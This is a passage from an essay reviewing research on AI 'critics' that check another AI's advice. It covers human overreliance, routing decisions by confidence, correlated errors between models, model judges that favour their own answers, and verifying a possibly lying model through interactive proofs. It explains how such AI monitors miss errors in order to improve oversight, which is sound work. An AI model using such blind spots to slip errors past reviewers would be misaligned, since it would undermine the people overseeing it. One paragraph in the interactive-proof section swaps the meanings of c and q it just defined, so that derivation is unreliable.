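This dislike is a practical problem, as it is with the devil's advocate in group discussions, because a hospital that chooses the software its staff like most may end up with the version that protects them least from overreliance.

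Deciding first also doesn't prevent overreliance, since the physicians who used CORA answered first and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. Deciding first may also increase underreliance. The dermatologists in Germany, who had already committed to an answer, corrected only 10% of their errors when the AI was right. But *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes five junior specialists who diagnosed cases first and then saw an AI's suggestions. They each corrected between 35% and 47% of their errors, though they sometimes adopted wrong suggestions too.

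A more recent kind of forcing function asks users to examine the AI's plan. Many AI tools now list the steps of a task before doing it, so users can spot mistakes early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict on the plan and draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

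People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that these questions reduced overreliance most effectively, and without adding to mental effort. But the only significant difference was between this group and the "what if" group, which accepted the most faulty plans. The difference between this group and people who had no exercise could be due to chance. So the "what if" questions may have increased overreliance, rather than the questions about assumptions reducing it. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

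GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about assumptions, so this remedy is already close to an AI critic. But a model that asks a question isn't claiming that something is wrong, so it can't raise a false alarm in the usual sense.

A true critic could make forcing less tiresome by limiting it to the cases where the critic objects. People would then pause over a few decisions instead of all of them. But they might think even less about the rest, so the critic would have to catch most of the errors.

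### Keeping the judgments separate

If people struggle to tell good advice from bad, another solution is to use a procedure that doesn't require it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case to break the tie.

Suppose that each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and that all their errors are independent. The final answer to a yes-or-no question is then right with probability

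*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*pq*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third those where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. In the worked example near the start, people alone got 700 of 1,000 cases right and the AI got 900. The formula gives 630 + 49 + 189 = 868 right decisions, compared with 848 for a single person who takes the AI's advice. Getting those 20 extra right decisions requires a second person in 340 cases, and copying the AI would still be more accurate, with 900 right.

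Real errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for everybody. Berger and colleagues therefore tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They combined answers people gave without AI and compared the results with the decisions of people who received AI advice. The combined answers were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

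This gain did not come from reducing overreliance. The table shows what happened when the AI and the first person disagreed.

| | One person with AI advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer was the AI's | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer was the first person's | 80% | 47% |

When the AI was wrong, the second person, who had not seen its answer, independently gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. People who received the advice directly adopted it only 20% of the time. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people who received its advice usually kept their own first answers even then.

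The two figures add up to 114% in one column and 118% in the other. A total of 100% would mean no ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones, so the second person was hardly better at this than the people with advice. The procedure mainly results in more agreement with the AI. Going by these averages, accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have been about as accurate as asking a second person. But in the datasets where people with advice already did better than the AI, the combined procedure did better still.

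Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In 1,000 cases like these, the procedure would gain roughly 80 right decisions where the AI was right and lose roughly 27 where it was wrong. The procedure would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong AI answer were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

The procedure also needs more staff, because a second person had to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. This makes the comparison a little unfair, since the people with AI advice had no colleague to consult. Nobody in the datasets worked under this procedure, and people may judge a case differently when they know it is disputed.

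The procedure also needs people who are reasonably good at the task. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, which people alone got right only 51% of the time, it did worse than three of the versions that showed people the AI's verdict with an explanation. It worked best when the second person was highly skilled. The least accurate third of people did 17 points better when someone from the most accurate third settled their disagreements with the AI than when they took AI advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every scan and call on a senior doctor only when they and the AI disagree.

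To help the person who breaks the tie, a critic could list objections to both answers without revealing which one is the AI's. This would reduce independence somewhat, but only in cases already in dispute.

### Whether the AI should go first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct medical test of whether it matters if physicians see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Some saw its analysis first, and others gave their own first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

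Physicians scored 75% on average without AI, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering on their own, and 85% when they consulted it before answering. The AI alone scored about 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who consulted the AI afterward, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice.

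The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. However, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (*p* = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. If thinking first led to better decisions, we would expect the opposite. This is probably because the AI was better than the physicians at these cases, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped. The scores average over cases where the AI was right or wrong, so thinking first may still have protected physicians from its mistakes.

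Another drawback of putting the AI second was that its analysis was no longer independent. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and these answers often influenced the model even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI went second, and 3% of the time when it went first. Software can easily fix this by giving the AI only the case and holding back its analysis until the physician has answered, but someone who asks a chatbot to confirm a diagnosis doesn't have that safeguard.

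The AI's second opinion raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The 12 lower scores support the warning in *AI Consilium* that a plausible second opinion can mislead a physician.

The trial also tested something like a critic. After the two analyses, the system could display where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. In an earlier trial with the same cases, ordinary access to GPT-4 had not significantly improved physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in the later trial to its design. They may be right, but the physicians' experience with AI could also have contributed, since 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. No group in the later trial used the system without the critiques, so nobody knows how much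 the critiques helped.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

People can't copy an AI's verdict if they don't see it. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested whether people make better use of an AI's work when its conclusion is hidden. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by careful human raters. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. The final verdict was the most common one, and the AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with it.

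The AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The researchers showed different parts of the AI's work to separate groups of about 70 people and compared these groups with one that had no help. The table gives the results for those 280 sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
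| Search results and selected quotations | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided (not significant) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Accuracy rose to 86% | Accuracy fell significantly |
| Full arguments for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the quotations helped without doing harm. They raised accuracy across all 280 sentences from about 69% without help to 73.3%, and no other kind of help made a significant difference. Search results alone did not help, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI picking out the relevant passages.

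People seem to have made mistakes mainly when they saw a verdict with support for it, such as reasoning or a confidence score. A wrong verdict on its own also lowered accuracy, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

The last row shows a simple form of debate, which people may have ignored. It contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. They think a better version might help more.

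The benefit of the quotations did not last. By a later round, people from the same pool had become better at checking facts, and their accuracy without help on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences. The fullest help, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, now made people less accurate than no help. A tool that helps new staff may therefore make experienced staff less accurate, and an employer would miss this by testing it only once.

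People also read less of the evidence when they have an explanation. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims using an AI's verdict, its confidence score and two documents they could open on the same screen. Of the people who got no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. Even the lower figures are high compared with earlier studies, in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to be an easy way to get more people to open it.

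The participants accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change these rates. Warren and colleagues think access to evidence helped people judge the AI critically. But every participant saw the verdict and could open the evidence, so the experiment didn't measure how much difference the evidence made. The alternative to accepting the verdict was to "do more research", which is easier than overruling the AI.

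Hiding the AI's verdict does more harm as the AI becomes more accurate. With the more accurate AI that Irons and colleagues used, people who saw only passages rejected correct answers most often.

The AI still chooses which evidence people see. A critic could search for passages the first AI left out and add them to the list. This would give people more evidence without making them decide which system to believe.

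### Letting the AI decide when its confidence is high

The DeepMind researchers applied routing by confidence to the same 1,918 sentences. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of people without help was right on 80.6%. When the AI decided the 1,638 sentences on which it was more confident and people decided the other 280 without help, accuracy was 89.3%. When people saw the quotations for those 280, overall accuracy was 91.3%. That was nearly 30% fewer errors than the AI made alone, with people judging only 15% of the sentences.

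Much of the gain came from having several people vote on each sentence. With the quotations, individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, while majorities were right on 84.5%. With only one person per sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8% instead of 91.3%. A doctor who decides alone would get only the smaller gain.

Practice may explain some of the rest. The unaided judgments came from the first round, while the group that saw the quotations could include people who had taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, with practised people, routing without help reached 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these sentences, and they acknowledge not testing it on new ones.

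In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied which decisions to leave to people and which to the AI. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them the probability, based on GPT-4o's output, that each statement was true. For each probability *x*, the researchers estimated *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people judged correctly after seeing that number. The AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so a person should decide only when *V*(*x*) is larger than both.

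When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment helped. When it was below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and leave the rest to people.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested several policies on new participants. The figure for the AI alone comes from the AI's record rather than from a group of participants.

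| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

Routing gave the best results and reduced the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability helped when they judged every statement, but it made almost no difference once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about. This is unsurprising, because a probability close to 50% contains little information. The DeepMind quotations could still help in uncertain cases because they gave people facts to work with.

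The participants' main error was underreliance. They gave about the right weight to the AI's probabilities but too much to their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its probability was 50%, but this reduced their accuracy little. A critic that made these people more sceptical of the AI would probably have made their decisions worse.

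The case for routing weakens as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still leave some statements to people, but it would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate applies to members of the public checking facts, and specialists might contribute more.

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School suggests a similar approach in radiology, in which the AI should read the scans on which it is confident and clinicians should read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure. His team's study of 227 radiologists, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, found that an AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them by one measure. The AI's help did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little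 weight. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain.

This would leave many of the scans unseen by any doctor, which may conflict with laws that require human oversight. It also works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. That was true for the DeepMind fact-checker, but a hospital would have to confirm it for its own scanners and patients, and keep checking.

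Routing leaves the AI's confident mistakes in place even when the confidence scores are good. The DeepMind fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that people never saw, so even perfect reviewers could have corrected fewer than half.

A critic could probably help most here, by checking the confident answers and sending the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose it caught half of the 125 errors and objected to 5% of the roughly 1,500 right answers. People would have about 140 sentences to review on top of the 280 they already had, an increase of 50%. The AI would have got slightly under half of the added sentences wrong. The false alarms would mostly just take up time, provided the reviewers could recognise them.

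## Whether a critic sees errors that the advising AI and the person miss

Supporters and sceptics of AI critics disagree about whether a real critic could catch many of an accurate AI's mistakes without raising too many false alarms. A critic improves decisions only if its warnings tell people something they don't already know. That depends on how many errors it catches, how often it raises false alarms, and how often it misses the same errors as the advising AI and the person.

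Errors that the person and the AI both make, like the 30 in the worked example near the start, are the hardest to correct. A critic can't fix these by supporting the person's first answer, so it has to notice something they both missed.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a critic catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. The table shows the results over 1,000 answers for a weaker and a stronger advising AI.

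| | 10% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 80 | 8 |
| False warnings | 90 | 99 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 47% | 7% |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |

The critic is equally good in both columns, but it has far fewer errors to find in the right-hand one. For half of its warnings there to be true, it could wrongly flag only about one in 120 correct answers. Developers can make a critic report fewer problems, as OpenAI could with CriticGPT, but it then misses more errors.

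In laboratory experiments, most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right, so they ignore some true ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. A person who did this, choosing warnings at random, would follow up 47% of those in the left-hand column and look into about 38 of the 100 errors. In the right-hand column, they would follow up 7% and look into fewer than one of the ten errors.

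Hospitals have long had the problem of staff ignoring alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions. Many of these overrides were probably sensible, and the most common recorded reason was that the clinician had noted the problem and would take precautions. But alerts that clinicians override 98.5% of the time give little protection when they are right. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some cases staff had deliberately switched the alarms off.

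False alarms do not always have this effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the traffic themselves. Findings about drivers are mixed too. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions one experiment in which false alarms were useful, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

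In the laboratory, the cry-wolf effect is much smaller when people can check an alarm against other data, as air traffic controllers can by looking at the radar. So a critic whose warnings take seconds to check could probably raise many false alarms without losing people's attention, though 47% of alarms being false is far below the 93% in the right-hand column.

People also miss a larger share of targets when they search for rare ones themselves. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of visual searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and researchers have found it hard to reduce, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains. So as the advising AI improves, people probably get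 worse at spotting its remaining errors, and they also have more reason to ignore the critic.

### What silence is worth

Most answers get no warning, and how far a person can trust those answers depends on the critic's blind spots. In the left-hand column above, an unflagged answer is wrong only 2.4% of the time. If the critic instead shares many of the adviser's blind spots and catches only 30% of the errors rather than 80%, an unflagged answer is wrong 8% of the time (70 of 880). That is only slightly better than the 10% error rate without a critic, and the person can't tell from the screen which kind of critic checked the answer.

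A critic can also miss a larger share of the adviser's errors as the adviser improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had AI models of different sizes solve school maths problems, then had the same checker, GPT-4o mini, judge the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The checker accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large, apparently because the larger model's mistakes were subtler.

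A stronger checker, GPT-4.1, did much better on a harder set of problems. The adviser, a mid-sized model, got 39% of the answers wrong, and GPT-4.1 missed only about 5% of those errors. But it flagged 46% of all answers, which implies that it also flagged roughly 15% of the correct ones. About four in five of its warnings were still right because the adviser was wrong so often. If the adviser were wrong 1% of the time, and GPT-4.1 missed errors and flagged correct answers at the same rates, only about 6% of its warnings would be right.

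Rajput and colleagues also show why an employer can't use the critic to measure how often the adviser is wrong. In one run, the critic's verdicts implied that about 3% of the answers reaching users were wrong, but the true figure varied between 14% and 32%.

Tests with planted errors may overstate how well a critic catches the errors an AI actually makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that a particular model tends to make. The bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT fall between these two kinds of error, since people chose them partly because an existing critic had missed them.

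### How often models make the same mistakes

An advising AI and a critic that learned from much the same text may have learned the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher rate, 87%, for 15 models on legal questions.

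These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the share of the adviser's errors that a critic would miss. A critic can object if it gets the right answer or a different wrong one. If a critic would also be wrong on half of the questions the adviser got wrong, and would choose the adviser's answer on 60% of those, it would approve 30% of the adviser's errors.

In the Colombian results, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on nearly every question some model could have corrected any errors by the others. But the majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), because the models that answered correctly were often outvoted.

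Some errors seem to be common to nearly all models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). That is about twice as many as the overlap between pairs of models would predict. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few of those may have had a faulty answer key, which would also make every model appear to fail. Still, no critic drawn from this group would have known the answer to a problem that all 67 got wrong, though it might have noticed a flaw in someone else's solution.

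Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, where "right" meant agreeing with most of 100 people. Many of the items were ambiguous. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, so their errors overlapped less.

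A similar contrast appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier work on other questions.

### Whether overlap grows as models improve

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The models in both studies are now old. The more recent *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared each model with its reasoning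 mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. The pattern remained when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong in both modes, so harder questions do not explain it.

More similar errors do not necessarily mean more shared errors. If one model is wrong with probability *a* and another with probability *b*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

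*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, share 153 errors in 1,000 questions. Two better models that are each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, share only 31. Decisions would be much more accurate with the better models. But if a critic can object only when it would answer correctly itself, the better critic misses 62% of its adviser's errors, compared with 51% for the weaker one, so the absence of an objection rules out a smaller share of errors.

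### Whether models favour answers like their own

A critic may also be too lenient towards answers from models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers as right or wrong. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

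Models can be much worse at catching errors in medical answers that they produced themselves. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six fairly small models questions about medical images, then had each model check the answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced the answer itself, even though it wasn't told where the answer came from.

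Not all of this leniency is bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a model that can't solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer only because it can't tell the answer is wrong. The paper proposes comparing how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats those of an equally capable model. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, which addresses part of the objection. Self-preference also varies a lot between judges. *UDA* (2025) reports that some judges overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

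The reason a critic misses errors affects which remedy would work, but not how many errors get through to the person relying on it. Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce bias but would not help a critic that lacks the relevant knowledge.

### What might reduce the overlap

An obvious remedy is to use a critic from a different developer. Several studies compare how strongly errors correlate within a family of models, usually from one developer, and between families. Chen used a set of general questions and a harder set. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models that judge labels for products sold online. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used two methods to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity.

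| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, general questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In every row, errors are less correlated across model families than within them, but they are far from independent. Gorbett and colleagues also found that the lower correlation hardly reduced how often two models accepted the same false claim. With the first method, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the second, it was slightly higher across families.

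A critic from a different developer helps only if it is about as accurate as one from the adviser's developer. Suppose the adviser and the critic are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. By the formula above, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of the adviser's errors that the critic also makes from 42% to 33%. But if the critic from the other developer is wrong on 15% of questions, the share rises back to 43%.

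Experiments that test models on checking answers, rather than producing them, are more favourable to AI critics. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem and measured how much accuracy improved when a checker filtered the answers. Accuracy improved most when the checker came from a different model family than the model that wrote the answer, and least when models checked their own work. Stronger models were more likely to accept errors from their own family but slightly less likely to accept errors from others. The gains were largest in maths and logic, where a checker can go through the working step by step.

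Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs and documents that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

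Measuring how a critic's answers differ from the adviser's may be a better way to choose a critic than considering who made it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for diversity and compared their majority votes with those of equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left more questions unanswered. That could be a better result in a hospital, where a doctor can take the unanswered questions.

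None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training data, because models from different developers also differ in size, design and ability.

Tools and outside evidence should reduce the overlap between the adviser's and the critic's errors more reliably, because the result of a database search does not depend on what the critic learned in training. A citation checker that searches a court database can flag a nonexistent case even if the adviser and the critic, working from memory, both treat it as real. The evidence for this is still mostly indirect. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that models tended to fail together, and confidently, particularly when they answered from memory or used a standard search system. Adding an ordinary search tool is not enough if it returns the same misleading passage to both models.

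Jin and colleagues provide the best evidence that a narrower task can help. When a model answered a medical question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. They then had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish its original answer from an alternative, such as which side of the body a finding was on. A fresh copy looked only for that detail, without seeing either answer. This check caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had previously accepted, and overturned 12% of the right ones.

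A narrow task can expose errors that the same model misses when it judges the whole answer. But if 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the model would correctly flag 24 of them and wrongly flag about 109 of the 900 right answers. A later version reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a further 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative, and was also better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones.

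### The person's blind spots and the missing measurement

A critic that differs from the adviser may still miss the same errors as the person. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite an analysis of 2,133 written medical cases in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. But they also cite evidence that cancers radiologists find hard to see on mammograms are hard for AI too.

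How much people's and models' errors overlap depends on the task. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of specially trained models and a panel of experts judged 89 research pitches. The models were wrong on 33 and the experts on 52. Both were wrong on 20, close to the roughly 19 expected if their errors were independent. By contrast, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and models both had most trouble noticing when a chain of reasoning left something out. A critic may therefore be least useful for catching omissions.

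Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how much a model's errors overlap with their clinicians' errors on their own cases before adopting it. Clinicians would diagnose each case without AI, the model would diagnose it separately, and experts would establish the right answer. The hospital would then count how often both were right, only one was right, or both were wrong. Separate diagnoses matter because an AI that sees a physician's diagnosis first may repeat it, as GPT-4 often did in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

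To find out whether a critic catches errors that the advising AI and the person both miss, researchers would have to test the critic, the adviser and the unaided person on the same cases, using real errors rather than planted ones. They would report how often the critic flags answers that both the adviser and the unaided person got wrong, how often it flags the adviser's other errors, and how often it objects to right answers. They could then compare critics from the same developer as the adviser, critics from other developers, and narrow critics with tools on those cases. To Amoei and colleagues' knowledge, nobody has published such a comparison even without the critic, for clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases.

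The main obstacle to testing this is the number of cases needed. In Amoei and colleagues' invented example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%, about twice the overlap expected by chance. That leaves only 15 shared errors on which to test a critic. If it caught nine of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%. The test would also need a second stage in which people see the critic's warnings before they decide, because a critic that catches most shared errors does no good if people dismiss its warnings.

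## Whether people can check what a critic says

A critic may find a real error that the doctor and the advising AI both missed, but the doctor still has to decide whether to believe the critic. If checking the warning is easier than judging the original recommendation, the doctor can correct the mistake without having to trust the critic. If it is just as hard, a doctor who accepts the warning is simply trusting the critic instead of the advising AI.

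### From a failing test to a prognosis

Warnings differ greatly in how hard they are to confirm. The examples in this table are invented.

| Who can confirm the warning | Example |
|---|---|
| Anyone, in a minute or two | A critic reports that a billing program charges customers twice if they press "pay" twice, and supplies a test that shows it happening. |
| Someone with expertise | A critic objects that a case cited in a legal brief does not apply, because it concerned the sale of goods and the dispute is about services. |
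| Nobody, in the time available | A critic objects that an 84-year-old patient would probably live longer without the recommended operation. |

A programmer can check a critic's claim about code by running a test, and so could the programmer's manager. If a critic draws a distinction between two legal cases, a lawyer can read them and decide whether it matters, but the client probably can't. If the claim is about whether to operate, an experienced surgeon may have an opinion, but nobody can find out beforehand how long that patient would live with the operation and without it.

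A critic can make a warning easier to check by quoting the evidence for it. Judging the statement "The dose is too high" takes expertise. But if the critic quotes the prescription for 40 mg and the line in the hospital's guideline that limits patients with this level of kidney function to 20 mg, almost anyone can see the conflict. The doctor can then decide whether there is a good reason to exceed the guideline for this patient.

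Some warnings look easy to confirm but aren't. A critic that quotes a real passage to dispute an answer could mislead people, much as CORA's citations seem to have misled physicians, because deciding whether the passage settles the question takes expertise.

The Fargo arrest shows how much a critic's choice of objection matters. If a critic had objected that Angela Lipps did not look enough like the suspect, the detectives would have had to compare the faces again. If it had objected that nothing placed her in North Dakota, they would have turned to her bank records, which were much easier to judge.

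A developer could restrict a critic to warnings that anyone can confirm. This would remove most of the danger that people come to depend on the critic itself, but the critic could not address whether the 84-year-old should have the operation, which may be the most important question in the case.

### Checking an answer by asking questions

In theoretical computer science, an *interactive proof* is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption so that the verifier can be a person and the prover a language model.

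The model makes a claim, which stays fixed. In each round, the person picks something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person does the check. The person accepts the claim once enough checks pass, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out first. They don't need to know how the model reached its answer.

The guarantee depends on two limits that somebody has to establish for each kind of task:

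- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, whatever the model answers.
- 1 − *c* is the highest probability that the person carries out the check wrongly, so they do it correctly with probability at least *c*.

A false claim is certain to fail a check only when the check exposes the error and the person makes no mistake. If *c* is the probability that the check exposes the error and *q* is the probability that the person makes a mistake, the claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The upper limit on its probability of passing several successive checks is the product of the limits for each check.

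Suppose an AI has copied the drug doses of 200 patients from their records into a table and claims that every entry is right. A pharmacist repeatedly picks an entry at random and compares it with the patient's record, doing so correctly 95% of the time. To be cautious, assume that every mistake leads the pharmacist to pass a table that contains errors or fail one that doesn't.

| Random checks | Half the entries wrong: table passes | One entry wrong: table passes | No entries wrong: table passes |
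|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 98.6% | 86% |
| 5 | 4% | 97.6% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 95.4% | 60% |

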